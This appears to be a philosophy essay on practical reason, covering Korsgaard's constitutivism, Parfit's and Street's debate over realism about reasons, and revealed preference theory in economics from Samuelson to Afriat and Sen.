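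In *How We Can Be Free*, Korsgaard (2024) returns to an old example of hers, in which scientists have put a device in your brain that controls what you think. You decide to spend the morning working, then realise that the device must have produced that decision. You rebel and decide to go shopping, then realise that it must have produced that decision too. Trying to outguess the device can only stop you from choosing, so you have to ignore it and decide as if you were free.

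She accepts that introspection can't rule out that people are always passive in this way, because they observe only one thought following another. But she claims that the doubt makes no practical difference, since nothing would count as acting on the belief that one is passive.

Nagel (1996), in *Universality and the Reflective Self*, a commentary on the lectures, asks why the reflecting self has to decide anything instead of just watching what the rest of the person does. The example of the device suggests an answer. If Mara resolves to sit back and see what happens, she will probably spend the evening on the sofa, and that will have been her choice. People do sometimes find themselves watching their own actions, for example in a panic, but they have then stopped deciding.

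So a forecast can't replace Mara's judgement, though her judgement may still be wrong. Self-knowledge also matters, because a person can test only the motive she thinks she has. If Mara believes she wants to phone her sister out of affection, but really wants forgiveness for an old quarrel, she may approve of a motive she doesn't have.

Korsgaard follows Butler in distinguishing the authority of reflection from its power. People often fail to do what they have decided to do, so reflection is not irresistible. But they feel guilt and regret when they fail, and she thinks they thereby concede the thinking self's right to govern. Guilt is weak evidence of such a right, since a man who has given up his religion for good reasons may still feel guilty about working on the Sabbath.

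### A law of one's own

Kant argues from freedom to morality. In Korsgaard's reconstruction, the argument has five steps:

1. A rational will must regard itself as free, which means that nothing outside it, including the person's desires, determines what it chooses.
2. The will is a kind of cause, and every cause operates according to some law.
3. Nothing outside a free will can give it a law, so it must be its own law.
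4. The only principles that bind such a will are ones that are laws because of their universal form.
5. So the law of a free will is the categorical imperative, which tells people to act only on principles that they could will as universal laws.

The second step seems to confuse laws that can't be broken, like the law of gravity, with rules that people set for themselves and often break. Korsgaard also offers a version that avoids this problem, in which a will can't choose without a reason, and reasons come from principles. If Mara stays home because she is tired, she seems committed to accepting that being equally tired in similar circumstances would be a reason to stay home on another night.

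Kant calls the principle on which someone acts a maxim, which includes both what the person does and why. Korsgaard illustrates this with three maxims based on an example in Plato's *Republic* of a man who has borrowed a friend's weapon.

| What he does | Why | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps his own weapon | He wants it for himself | Good |
| Refuses to return his friend's weapon | He wants it for himself | Bad |
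| Refuses to return his friend's weapon | The friend has gone mad and may hurt someone | Good |

Wanting a weapon for oneself can't make the bad maxim bad, because there is nothing wrong with keeping one's own weapon for that purpose. Refusing to return a friend's weapon can't either, because that is the right thing to do if the friend has gone mad. Korsgaard concludes that a maxim's goodness depends on how its act and purpose fit together, much as walls and a roof make a house only when they are arranged to keep out the weather. The maxim is good if its act and purpose fit in such a way that a person can will it as a law. Kantians commonly object to the bad maxim on the grounds that if everybody kept borrowed things whenever they liked them, nobody would lend, and the borrower could not carry out his plan.

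That explanation assumes that the law has to cover everybody, which the argument from freedom doesn't show. Korsgaard therefore distinguishes the categorical imperative from what she calls the moral law, a distinction Kant doesn't make. The categorical imperative requires only that a person act on maxims she can will as laws. The moral law is stricter, and allows only maxims that every rational being could accept as part of a workable scheme of cooperation. An egoist whose law is to serve his own interests over his whole life obeys the categorical imperative, and he might keep his friend's weapon without breaking any law he recognises.

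In her later paper, Korsgaard argues that Kant had less to prove than he thought. He believed morality needed a special defence because the rule that people should take the means to their ends seemed to need none. He supposed that someone who wants to be healthy already has a motive to exercise. She replies that people commit themselves to exercising when they set out to become healthy, not when they merely want to be. So the rule about means comes from the nature of willing, just as the categorical imperative does. If she is right, people like Hutcheson, who limit practical reason to finding means, already accept a requirement that desire alone can't explain. But she admits that Kant still needed to connect acting on one's own principles with acting on principles that would hold for anyone.

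### Practical identity

According to Korsgaard, the scope of a person's law depends on her practical identity, a description under which she values herself and finds her life worth living, such as being a friend, a Catholic or a citizen. Most people have a jumble of these identities, and each brings its own reasons and obligations. A psychiatrist may need no reason to keep a patient's secrets other than being a psychiatrist. If Mara thinks she should phone because she is a sister, a man who attaches no importance to being a brother would not have the same reason.

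Korsgaard accepts that such identities have differed between societies. A medieval knight whose identity was his reputation could lose part of himself by refusing a duel. She says people who violate the identities most important to them are "for all practical purposes dead or worse than dead".

G. A. Cohen, an Oxford philosopher who also commented on the lectures, thought it a huge exaggeration to say that obligations always involve a threat to one's identity. In an example quoted by the blogger Matthew Wang Downing, Cohen says he could give nothing to help the distant dying, feel bad about himself, and still be himself in every sense that matters. Velleman (2020), in *Self to Self*, points out that someone in an identity crisis loses a coherent picture of who he is, but nobody doubts that he is still the same person. Korsgaard's claim is more believable if she means the loss of this picture,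 though most people can tell a lie without losing even that.

Cohen's best-known objection concerns a Mafioso who lives by a code of strength and honour. When the code requires him to do something hideous and he is tempted to back out, he steels himself, because backing out would betray who he is. He seems to have an obligation, just as Korsgaard describes. She replied that he does have a real obligation of a kind, but also a deeper one to be a good person, and that he would give up his role if he reflected far enough.

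*Deep Reflection* defends Korsgaard along similar lines, by tracing immoral actions to inadequate reflection. A critic will ask for evidence that the Mafioso has reflected too little, other than the fact that he is still a Mafioso. Requiring his commitments to be consistent with one another isn't enough, since they may already be. Graves likewise argues that removing incompatible commitments can't by itself account for moral obligation. So Korsgaard's argument has to appeal to an identity that the Mafioso already has and can't coherently disown.

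### Valuing humanity

Korsgaard thinks that being human is itself a practical identity. People can stop being Mafiosi or Catholics, but they need some practical identity, because without one they would have no reasons and, being reflective, could not act. This need comes from being reflective animals, not from any particular role. So if people take any of their roles to give them reasons, Korsgaard argues, they must also think it matters that they are human beings. The same argument applies to critics of liberalism who say that people need ties to particular communities. Their claim is about what all human beings need, so they can't make it merely as members of one community.

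Korsgaard also uses this argument to end the regress of endorsements. Whenever a person endorses a motive or a role, they can ask what justifies the endorsement. But if they ask whether it matters what human beings do, they can't answer no and still act for reasons.

Bagnoli (2021), in *The Sources and Stances of Moral Normativity*, notes a major difficulty: the fact that nobody could value anything without humanity doesn't make humanity valuable. Nobody could value anything without oxygen either. Bagnoli reports that Korsgaard now makes a more modest claim, that people who value anything express a value they necessarily place on themselves. Even this is open to doubt, because a man who despises himself may care deeply about his daughter's happiness. Korsgaard could reply that he still treats his caring as good enough to act on, but most people mean much more than that by respect for humanity.

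Valuing other people's humanity takes a further step. Consistency requires a person to admit that other people's desires give them reasons, just as hers give her reasons, but an egoist can admit this and still ignore those reasons. Korsgaard answers that reasons can't be private, drawing on Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument about language. If a word stood for a sensation that one person could never describe to anyone else, nothing would count as using it wrongly, and so it would mean nothing. She thinks reasons, like the meanings of words, are public. For example, when a student asks for a meeting and his teacher suggests three o'clock tomorrow, they are working out one decision together.

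In another of her examples, someone is tormenting a stranger, who asks, "How would you like it if someone did that to you?" The tormentor can't hear this as mere noise. He realises that he would resent such treatment and think the other person ought to stop, so he has to admit that he ought to stop too. The example shows that other people's claims are hard to ignore, but not that ignoring them is irrational. A tormentor could understand the question perfectly and answer that he would hate it, and that this is why he makes sure he is the stronger one. Similarly, chess rivals can explain their reasons to each other after a game without having shared an aim.

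### Pain

Pain is a difficult case for Korsgaard, because it seems bad whatever anyone decides about it. She denies that its painfulness consists entirely in how it feels. Nausea, migraine and a pinch are very different sensations, and she thinks what they have in common is that people are inclined to fight them. This would explain why lying down or taking a tranquilliser helps even though, in her view, the sensation stays the same.

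She concludes that pain is the perception of a reason, not a reason itself. A hungry animal has a reason to eat because it will die if it doesn't, and it perceives that reason through its discomfort. On this view, a toothache is evidence of a threat to the body, and the threat, not the pain, is the person's reason to see a dentist. This account fits hunger well but is less convincing for a dying patient whose pain signals nothing that anyone can still prevent. The doctors' obvious reason to relieve that pain is how much it hurts.

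### Why be an agent?

Korsgaard's theory is a form of constitutivism, the view that some requirements bind people because they are part of what it is to act. Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, asks why anyone should care what it is to act. He imagines a "shmagent", who resembles an agent but lacks whatever aim is supposed to be essential to action. A shmagent who is told that he isn't really acting can answer that he is happy as he is. Similarly, a chess player has to follow the rules of chess, but that doesn't give anyone a reason to play chess rather than a similar game.

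The usual reply is that people can quit chess but not agency, since anyone who asks for a reason to be an agent is already deliberating. Enoch objects that someone forced to play a game may still have no reason to care about winning. Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism*, replies instead that the nature of agency could give agents authoritative reasons even if nobody has a reason to be an agent. That seems possible, since a mother has reasons to feed her child whether or not she had any reason to become a mother. But her reasons seem to come from the child's hunger, not from what it is to be a mother.

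Nagel has a similar objection to practical identity. Suppose a man lets killers shoot him because the only way to save himself is to betray several other people. He might have said that he couldn't have lived with himself if he had betrayed them. Nagel thinks this explanation is backwards. The man's reason not to betray the others was what it would have done to them, and that is also why he couldn't have lived with himself. Nagel can say this without believing in strange moral objects, because his realism, as *Action and Morality* explains, is the view that truths about reasons are independent of people's interests and attitudes.

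Korsgaard can agree that the man thought only about the people he was protecting. She would say that her theory explains why such a thought has authority over him, whereas Nagel can only express confidence that it does. But her explanation makes the man's reason depend on who he takes himself to be. If he had thought of himself as a Mafioso, the other people's deaths would have given him a reason only if her argument about humanity succeeds, while Nagel can say they would have given him one anyway.

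## Reasons that hold whatever one wants

Like Nagel, Derek Parfit believed that people have some reasons regardless of what they want or who they take themselves to be. Philosophers call this view realism about reasons. On this view, one use of reason is to find out what is worth wanting.

Parfit introduces the view in *Normativity* with a story. A young Swiss guest of the philosopher Richard Hare read a book by Camus and concluded in despair that nothing matters. Hare persuaded him that people who say something matters are only expressing their concern about it. The guest was concerned about several things, so he couldn't sincerely say that nothing mattered. Parfit thinks Hare overlooked another sense of the word, in which suffering, for example, matters whether or not people care about it. Hare never reminded his guest of this because he did not believe that anything could matter in that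 sense.

For Parfit, a reason is a fact that counts in favour of doing, wanting or believing something. He admits that this hardly defines a reason, since "counts in favour of" just means "gives a reason for". In an example from Parfit (2001), someone fails to notice that a canal is frozen. The ice gives him a reason not to jump in, though it can't influence him because he doesn't know about it.

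### The argument from agony

Subjectivists about reasons hold that all of a person's reasons depend on what she wants, or on what she would want after deliberating well. Deliberating well means getting the facts right, imagining the outcomes fully and avoiding wishful thinking. It doesn't require her to end up wanting anything in particular.

Many subjectivists accept that someone with no moral concerns may have no reason to be moral. Parfit's argument, from *On What Matters* (2011), uses a case in which that kind of answer is much harder to accept:

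1. Everyone has a reason now to avoid future agony.
2. If subjectivism is true, someone who still doesn't care about his future agony after ideal deliberation has no such reason.
3. So subjectivism is false.

Sobel, in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, accepts the first premise and rejects the second. His dispute with Parfit is partly about what pain is. Parfit thinks that having a sensation one dislikes is bad, but that no sensation is bad because of how it feels. In his view, people have no reason to dislike these sensations and simply do, as many dislike the squeak of chalk. He distinguishes this dislike from the desire not to be in pain. People can dislike only what they are feeling now, but they can want to avoid a pain next week, and he thinks they have a reason to want that.

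Sobel replies that disliking a sensation looks like a kind of desire, and an unusually well-informed one, because the person knows exactly what the sensation is like. If so, subjectivists can easily explain why someone in agony has a reason to stop it. Agony next week is harder for them to explain, but only if they count only present desires. Lin (2017), in *Future Desires, the Agony Argument, and Subjectivism about Reasons*, calls such theories "presentist" and identifies them as the argument's targets. A subjectivist could instead count future desires too, and say that a man who next week will desperately want the pain to end already has a reason to prevent it.

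This answer is awkward in other cases. Parfit's young Russian socialist expects to have a rich man's desires one day, so he would already have a reason to keep his inheritance to satisfy them. Subjectivists could avoid this result by counting only future likes and dislikes of experiences. They would then agree with Parfit that a person's future agony gives him a reason to avoid it whatever he wants today, though they would still trace that reason to his future dislike of the agony.

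### Indifference to future Tuesdays

Parfit's best-known example of a strange desire is a man with Future Tuesday Indifference. He cares about his pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he never cares about pain on a future Tuesday. He would choose an agonising operation next Tuesday over a much milder one next Wednesday. He knows that the operation will hurt just as much on a Tuesday and that he will be the one who feels it. When Tuesday comes, he minds the pain as much as anyone would.

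This man has no false beliefs about what will happen to him, and he has chosen an effective way to get what he wants. So he makes neither of the mistakes that Hume thought reasoning could reveal. Most people still find his preference irrational. If they are right, we can use reason to criticise what a person ultimately wants, not only how he pursues it.

Michael Smith's explanation is that the man's preferences draw an arbitrary distinction, which would be a structural fault, like inconsistency. *Natural Arbitrariness* (2010) quotes Parfit's answer that such a distinction is arbitrary because "what we prefer is in no way preferable". Someone who would rather see the dentist on Tuesday because she is singing in a concert on Wednesday also distinguishes between the days, but not arbitrarily. To tell the two cases apart, we have to decide which differences matter, and Parfit thinks that is already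 a question about reasons.

The American philosopher Sharon Street defends Future Tuesday Indifference by asking in detail what someone with this attitude would be like. In *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Richard Chappell describes the two versions she considers. In one, the man's preferences change at midnight. On Monday he plots to make sure the operation happens, and on Tuesday he struggles to cancel it, almost as if someone else took over his body for one day a week. In the other, a man called Indy has consistent preferences. Perhaps because of a bizarre evolutionary history, he feels detached from pain every Tuesday, like a Buddhist monk ignoring the heat of burning coals, so he doesn't seem so irrational when he books his operation for that day.

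Chappell objects that Indy doesn't really suffer on Tuesdays, so his choice may just be a sensible way to avoid suffering. Suppose he must choose between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday. Before the Tuesday suffering, someone will brainwash him into thinking it is Wednesday, so he can't detach himself. If he chooses Wednesday, he cares about Tuesday suffering after all, and if he chooses Tuesday, he looks as irrational as Parfit's man.

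This is a good objection to using Indy to make the indifference seem reasonable. But Street could accept that a consistent person might choose the Tuesday suffering and still deny that he would be making a mistake. She would then have to explain why nearly everyone thinks he would be. An obvious explanation is that humans descend from creatures that avoided injury whatever the day.

### Street's Darwinian dilemma

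Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value. People in very different cultures think they have reason to stay alive, to favour their own children over strangers and to return favours. Creatures with the opposite values would have walked off cliffs and attacked their young. She thinks people inherit basic tendencies rather than whole moral beliefs, and that these tendencies influence what they go on to believe. One example of such a tendency is a chimpanzee's inclination to help another that has groomed it. If humans had evolved more like lions, men might feel that killing another man's children was called for. Street admits the details are speculative but thinks the outline is sound enough to build on.

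For realists, some truths about value don't depend even on the attitudes that people would have after reflection. Street asks how natural selection is related to these truths, and thinks that neither available answer is acceptable:

- There is no relation. Selection then pushed people's values in directions that had nothing to do with the truth, and it would be an extraordinary coincidence if most of those values were correct. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat.
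- Selection tracked the truth. Our ancestors then did better because they could recognise what was really valuable. Parfit suggested something like this, that humans evolved to respond to reasons as cheetahs evolved to run fast. Street thinks this is bad science, because a simpler explanation is available.

On the simpler explanation, parents who thought they should look after their children left more descendants because they looked after them, whether or not what they thought was true. A creature benefits from noticing a fire because the fire could burn it, but a truth about reasons can't physically harm it. The tracking hypothesis also has trouble with values that many people now reject, such as the deep human tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of one's own group. Selection could explain this tendency, since favouring insiders mostly helps relatives and people likely to return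 the help, but few realists would want to say that it spread because outsiders really deserve worse.

A realist might say that people have corrected their inherited values by reflection. Street answers that people can test a value only against their other values, which have the same history. Another suggestion is that insight into value was a by-product of a more useful ability, as our capacity for astrophysics was. But the abilities behind astrophysics already helped our ancestors learn about their physical surroundings. Street argues that a similar ability to learn about value would either have evolved by tracking value, an explanation she rejects as bad science, or have appeared by luck, which is about as unlikely as an eye appearing by luck.

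### How realists reply

The most popular reply is that a third fact could explain why our values match the truth. David Enoch, for example, suggests that survival is usually good. Selection favoured creatures that aimed to survive, and so favoured the belief that survival is good. If that belief is true, evolution led people to the truth without anyone having to detect it.

Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, makes a similar argument about the claim that pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. If the claim is true, selection gave people many correct values by making them enjoy what helped them and dislike what harmed them. If it is false, people are badly wrong about value, and realists should admit it. Skarsaune concludes that, either way, Street's dilemma gives realists no new reason to doubt what they know.

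These explanations must assume a value to show that people were likely to get it right. Intelligent bees could just as easily assume that only the hive matters and explain how selection led them to see this. Realists can answer that nobody can check their eyesight without using their eyes or another sense. But an eye test can reveal that a person sees badly, whereas the bees' explanation was bound to favour the values they started with. So a third fact shows that realism is consistent with evolution but gives no independent support to anyone's values.

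In *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, Artiga (2015) instead defends the idea that evolution tracked moral truths, arguing that the three main objections to it fail. A realist who takes this view has to show that evaluative facts help explain how humans evolved, and so must compete with Street's explanation on scientific grounds.

Parfit compared knowing about reasons with knowing about numbers. According to an article on the website Farnam Street, he thought people could see that they have a reason to avoid future agony just as they can see that 1 + 1 = 2. The comparison helps with two worries. J. L. Mackie, an Australian philosopher, argued that normative facts would be too strange to exist, but numbers are strange too, and few people conclude that arithmetic is false. The other worry is that reasons can't be physically encountered, but neither can numbers.

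However, arithmetic seems to have helped our ancestors because it was correct. If two lions went into a cave and only one came out, anyone who thought the cave was empty was in danger. A realist could reply that the danger came from the remaining lion, and that the explanation needs no fact about numbers. That is a fair point, but mathematicians can also settle most of their disagreements by proof, while Kant and Bentham had no comparable way to settle theirs.

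Another common reply is that Street's argument proves too much. *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street’s Darwinian Dilemma* (2011) sets out the worry that it would also rule out independent truths about what people have reason to *believe*. Fingerprints on a gun would then be evidence only because of someone's attitudes, which is much harder to accept than the claim that a person's reasons to act depend on her attitudes. Street suspects that her argument does extend this far. Critics who find that incredible can take it as a sign that the argument is flawed, but they still have to find the flaw.

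### Between Hume and Kant

Street avoids her own dilemma by denying that values have to match anything independent of people. Guardo, in *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality*, quotes her 2008 definition: a fact is a reason for someone to act if that person's judgement that it is a reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of their other judgements about reasons. If Mara examines her belief that she should phone her sister, and it fits with everything else she takes to matter, she has a reason to phone. Natural selection helped give people the values they start from, and what is valuable for them depends on those values, so it is no coincidence that the two match.

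People can still be wrong about their reasons. A man who thinks that foreigners deserve worse treatment is mistaken if this belief would not survive a thorough comparison with the rest of his values. But this standard comes from his own values, so if they all supported his prejudice, he would not be mistaken.

Philosophers call Street's view Humean constructivism. Street agrees with Korsgaard that reasons depend on the standpoint of someone deciding what to do, and that reflection can overrule a desire. Unlike Korsgaard, she doesn't think reflection commits everyone to valuing humanity. She agrees with Hume that what people end up valuing depends on what they happened to care about to begin with. But Hume corrected moral feelings from a point of view people could share, whereas Street tests a person's judgements against that person's other judgements.

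Allan Gibbard imagines an ideally coherent Caligula who wants above all to make other people suffer and has no other values that conflict with this. Street has to accept that this Caligula has no reason to stop. On her view, other people have excellent reasons to stop him, but they can't say that he has misunderstood his own reasons.

Parfit thought that if this were the whole truth about reasons, nothing would matter. Street and several other philosophers reply to him in *Does Anything Really Matter?* (2016). On Street's view, things can matter *to* people even when they haven't noticed. Parfit would say that this only adds reflection to what Hare told his Swiss guest.

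### What agony shows

Street has a separate argument about pain, which she knows is the realist's best example. Some patients report that after taking certain drugs or having surgery, they feel the same sensation as before but it no longer bothers them. If a man with a broken leg took a drug that made him enjoy the sensation in his leg, it would seem wrong to insist that the sensation still gave him a reason to end it. If a realist answers that the sensation is no longer pain, then whether something is pain, and so whether it is bad, depends partly on the person's attitude to it.

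This is less of a problem for Parfit than Street suggests, because Parfit already thinks pain is bad only when people dislike it. He and Street can agree about the man with the broken leg, but they disagree about someone who will certainly be in agony next week and will hate it, but who doesn't care about it now, even after ideal deliberation.

Rawlette would say that the man's agony will be bad because of how it will feel, whatever he thinks of it today. Sinhababu would agree that it will be bad, but his hedonism leaves open whether this gives the man a reason to do anything. According to Parfit, the man has a reason to prevent the agony, and his indifference is a mistake even if nobody could convince him of it. Street would say that he has a reason to prevent it if something else he values counts against it, such as finishing a book next week or sparing his daughter the distress of seeing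 him in agony, and that otherwise he has none.

Nearly everyone feels sure that this man is making a mistake, and Parfit relies on that conviction. But Street's account also predicts it, since almost everyone inherited a strong concern to avoid injury. The conviction is therefore weak evidence for Parfit's view over hers. Parfit can reply that explaining why people are so sure doesn't show that they are wrong.

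## What choices reveal about preferences

If Street is right, Mara's reasons depend on what she already values, so anyone advising her must first find out what that is. Economists have mostly inferred what people value from what they buy, which outsiders can observe.

### From Samuelson to Afriat

By the 1930s, economists explained purchases by supposing that each buyer ranks combinations of goods and buys the highest-ranked one she can afford. Nobody could observe these rankings, and Samuelson wanted to do without them. *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024) quotes his aim of "eliminating the last vestiges of utility analysis" from economics.

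Samuelson replaced the ranking with a rule about purchases, now known as the weak axiom of revealed preference. Under this rule, someone who buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another never buys the other when she can afford the first. For example, suppose a woman buys peaches and plums in two different weeks, where (1, 4) means one kilo of peaches and four of plums.

| Price of peaches and plums | Cost of (1, 4) | Cost of (4, 1) | She buys |
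|---|---|---|---|
| $1 and $2 | $9 | $6 | (1, 4) |
| $2 and $1 | $6 | $9 | (4, 1) |

In the first week she spends $9 on (1, 4), although (4, 1) would have cost only $6. If she always prefers more fruit to less, she must rank (1, 4) above (4, 1), since she could have bought (4, 1) and spent the other $3 on more fruit. By the same reasoning, her purchase in the second week shows that she ranks (4, 1) above (1, 4). No ranking can place each bundle above the other, so her purchases violate the weak axiom.

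Samuelson derived most of the standard theory of demand from this axiom. For example, if the price of peaches rises and the buyer receives enough extra money to make up for it, she won't buy more peaches than before. But he could not derive a certain symmetry between goods. If buyers follow rankings and are again compensated for price changes, a small rise in the price of tea affects their purchases of coffee exactly as much as a small rise in the price of coffee affects their purchases of tea. Samuelson wrote in 1938 that he "cannot see that it is really an important problem".

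In 1950, Hendrik Houthakker pointed out that the weak axiom guarantees a ranking only in the unrealistic case of two goods. With three goods, a buyer's choices can form a cycle without violating it. In this example, each row shows what three bundles cost in one week, with her purchase in bold.

| Prices | A = (2, 1, 0) | B = (0, 2, 1) | C = (1, 0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 2) | **5** | 4 | 6 |
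| (2, 2, 1) | 6 | **5** | 4 |
| (1, 2, 2) | 4 | 6 | **5** |

She buys A when she could have had B, B when she could have had C, and C when she could have had A. No two of these purchases conflict. She chooses A over B, for example, but when she buys B, A is too expensive, and the same is true of the other two pairs. Yet the three together make her as inconsistent as the stamp collector who pays for a series of swaps and ends up with the stamp she started with. Houthakker's strong axiom rules out such circles of any length, and he showed that it implies everything the ranking theory does, including the missing symmetry. According to Beck, Samuelson then said he had always wanted a theory with exactly those implications. *Houthakker and Ville's contributions to demand theory* adds that Jean Ville had already given a general one-page proof, which economists largely ignored.

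These results concern what someone would buy at every possible price, but a researcher has only a finite list of actual purchases. Sydney Afriat showed in 1967 how to build a utility function, which gives each bundle a number for how highly the buyer ranks it, from such a list. Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024), in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*, state his theorem as follows. Let xₜ be the bundle someone buys in week t and pₜ that week's prices, so that pₜ·xₛ is what week s's bundle would have cost in week t. Then:

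- xₜ R xₛ means that pₜ·xₜ ≥ pₜ·xₛ. She bought xₜ when xₛ cost no more.
- xₜ P xₛ means that pₜ·xₜ > pₜ·xₛ. She bought xₜ when xₛ cost strictly less.

The generalized axiom of revealed preference forbids any chain of purchases x₁ R x₂ R … R xₖ in which xₖ P x₁. Unlike the strong axiom, it allows her to alternate between two bundles that cost the same, since she may like them equally. Afriat proved that the following four statements are either all true or all false:

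1. Some ranking explains all the purchases, and on that ranking she could always do better by changing her bundle slightly.
2. The purchases satisfy the generalized axiom.
3. There are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ such that uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of weeks.
4. A continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function explains all the purchases.

In the third statement, uₜ is how highly she ranks week t's bundle and λₜ is how much an extra dollar is worth to her that week. The inequality requires that no other bundle be better than the one she bought by more than its extra cost is worth to her. For the peaches and plums, it gives u₂ ≤ u₁ − 3λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − 3λ₂. Adding these gives 0 ≤ −3(λ₁ + λ₂), which is impossible when both λs are positive. A computer can quickly run the same check on a long list of purchases.

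If she had instead bought (4, 1) in the first week and (1, 4) in the second, her purchase would have cost $6 each week and the alternative $9. These purchases satisfy the axiom. One function that explains them scores x kilos of peaches and y kilos of plums as the smaller of x + 2y and 2x + y. At the first week's prices, nothing that costs $6 or less scores above 6, the score of (4, 1), and the same is true of (1, 4) in the second week. But other functions explain the purchases equally well, including some that rank (4, 1) above (1, 4) and some that rank it below. She couldn't afford the alternative in either week, so her purchases don't show which she would rather have.

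Afriat's theorem also assumes that the buyer always wants something more. Dziewulski and colleagues note that without this assumption, any purchases fit a person who is indifferent between everything. *New developments in revealed preference theory* (2019) explains that adding the requirement that the utility function be concave rules out no further data. Concavity roughly means that a mixture of two bundles is never worse than the worse of them, so a list of purchases like these could never show that someone prefers extremes to mixtures.

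### Three claims about revealed preference

Afriat proved that a consistent buyer behaves *as if* she were maximising something. Whether she really is doing so is another matter, and Beck distinguishes three claims that economists have made under the name of revealed preference:

- A research programme. Economists can build utility functions from observed choices and use them to predict choices that they haven't observed.
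- A thesis about evidence. Economists should consider only evidence about what people choose, and not what people report or what psychologists and neuroscientists find.
- A thesis about what preferences are. To say that someone prefers tea to coffee is only to say that she chooses tea when coffee is available.

*Paul Samuelson and Revealed Preference Theory* (Hands 2014) likewise treats revealed preference as a broad framework that contains several quite different theories. Someone can use Afriat's methods without accepting either the thesis about what preferences are or the thesis about evidence. Beck rejects both theses but thinks the methods are useful when combined with other evidence. The first thesis would support the second, because if preferences are simply patterns of choice, no evidence beyond choices seems necessary.

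#### The spoonful of wasabi

The usual objection to this thesis is that choices also depend on beliefs. In an example that Beck takes from the philosopher Johanna Thoma, Sam eats a spoonful of wasabi paste because she thinks it is avocado. If her choice were her preference, she would have preferred wasabi, and we should expect her to eat it again. To find out what she wanted, we need to know what she thought was on the spoon, and we can't work that out from her behaviour unless we already know something about what she wants.

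Standard models of shopping avoid the problem by assuming that buyers know everything relevant about the goods. Without that assumption, even the woman's purchases of peaches and plums may be consistent. Perhaps she thinks that expensive fruit is riper, and so buys mostly whichever fruit costs more that week. In that case, she didn't see the bundles on offer as the same in both weeks, so her purchases don't conflict.

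#### Whether a preference can explain a choice

Another common objection is that economists use preferences to explain choices. If a man's preference for the vegetarian dish is nothing more than his choosing it, then "he chose it because he preferred it" means only that he chose it because he chose it.

Some philosophers reply that one choice can explain another. Someone who takes coffee over tea will usually also prefer a coin toss for coffee to a coin toss for tea, and if she had chosen differently the first time, she would have chosen differently the second. Beck answers that this depends on how the first choice changes. Suppose the coffee drinker reaches for the coffee, but someone switches the cups and she picks up the tea. She will still prefer the coin toss for coffee, because something else about her caused both choices, rather than the first causing the second.

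Beck also uses an example from Francesco Guala, a philosopher of economics. Neither Tony nor Vince gives money for the neighbourhood Christmas fair. Tony thinks nobody else will give and is sorry the fair won't happen, while Vince hates Christmas fairs. They make the same choice, but Tony's regret is a sign that he would contribute if he expected others to. A defender of revealed preference can say that the two men differ only in what they would choose in other circumstances. But the defender would have trouble explaining why Tony's regret is evidence of what Tony would do unless he accepts that it shows something about Tony's motives.

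### Thoma's defence

Thoma defends the idea that preferences, as economists use the term, are patterns of choice. In Thoma's example, a woman drinks coffee one day because she wants the taste, and tea the next because she has an important meeting and wants to stay calm. To give her a consistent ranking, an economist must distinguish coffee on an ordinary day from coffee before a meeting, and likewise for tea. Thoma points out that people seldom think in such detail. On the ordinary day, the woman wanted coffee and didn't think about meetings. Since the economist's ranking matches no attitude the woman has formed, Thoma thinks it better to treat the ranking as a description of what she chooses.

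Beck replies that a mental state needn't be conscious. The woman's preference could be whatever process in her leads to coffee on ordinary days and tea before meetings, even if she is aware of only part of it. If we had watched her only on days without meetings, "She always prefers coffee" would fit every choice we had seen, but it would be false, and we would discover this when she chose tea before her next meeting. Thoma could reasonably say that the pattern includes what she would choose on days nobody has watched. But this makes preferences harder to observe, which removes much of the original appeal of identifying them with choices.

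Thoma's answer to the wasabi problem is that economists may use information about Sam's beliefs but not her motives. They should describe Sam's options as she sees them, including any feature that would change her choice if she believed it was there. Beck objects that these are exactly the features Sam's preferences respond to, so the economist is still using information about her motives. Thoma has a fair reply where experiments are possible, because a researcher can change the label on the jar and observe what Sam chooses without any theory of why she chooses it. But with only a record of past choices, the researcher has to guess which features mattered, and this requires some idea of what someone like Sam wants.

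I think Beck is right that preferences explain choices and are not identical to them, but that alone gives preferences no authority. If Mara's preference is whatever process produces her choices, it includes her inertia when the next video starts by itself. The philosopher Daniel Hausman defines a preference more strictly, as a person's ranking of two options after she has considered everything she thinks is relevant. That sounds much more like what she values. But Beck notes that, on Hausman's view, people with true beliefs never choose against their preferences. This is hard to reconcile with Mara concluding one evening that she should phone her sister and then watching a video anyway.

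### Manners and commitment

*Set-Rationalizable Choice and Self-Stability* (2009) describes a diner who chooses apple pie over brownies, but switches to the brownies on hearing that there is also chocolate mousse. He seems irrational, since the mousse he doesn't want shouldn't affect how he ranks the other two. The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen gives an example with the same structure in which the person is sensible. A polite guest at a dinner party takes nothing when one apple is left in the bowl, but takes an apple when there are two. He likes apples equally in both cases, but he doesn't want to take the last one.

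In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), Sen argues that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. The usual response is to describe the options more fully. Taking the last apple and taking one of two apples are different acts, so the guest isn't inconsistent. But if every difference between two situations could count, nobody would ever be inconsistent, because no two situations are exactly alike. The woman with the peaches could say she was choosing fruit in different weeks. We have to decide which differences it makes sense to care about, as we did with the man who is indifferent to pain on future Tuesdays, and we can't decide that from the choices alone.

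Sen had earlier criticised the assumption that people always choose what is best for themselves. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes his remark in a 1977 essay that choice "may reflect a compromise among a variety of considerations", of which the person's own welfare may be only one. Sen uses "commitment" to mean choosing something while believing that another available option would be better for oneself. For example, a man might visit a difficult uncle in hospital every Sunday, knowing that he would have a much nicer time at home. His choices are consistent, so an economist could construct a utility function that he maximises, but that function wouldn't measure how well his life is going.

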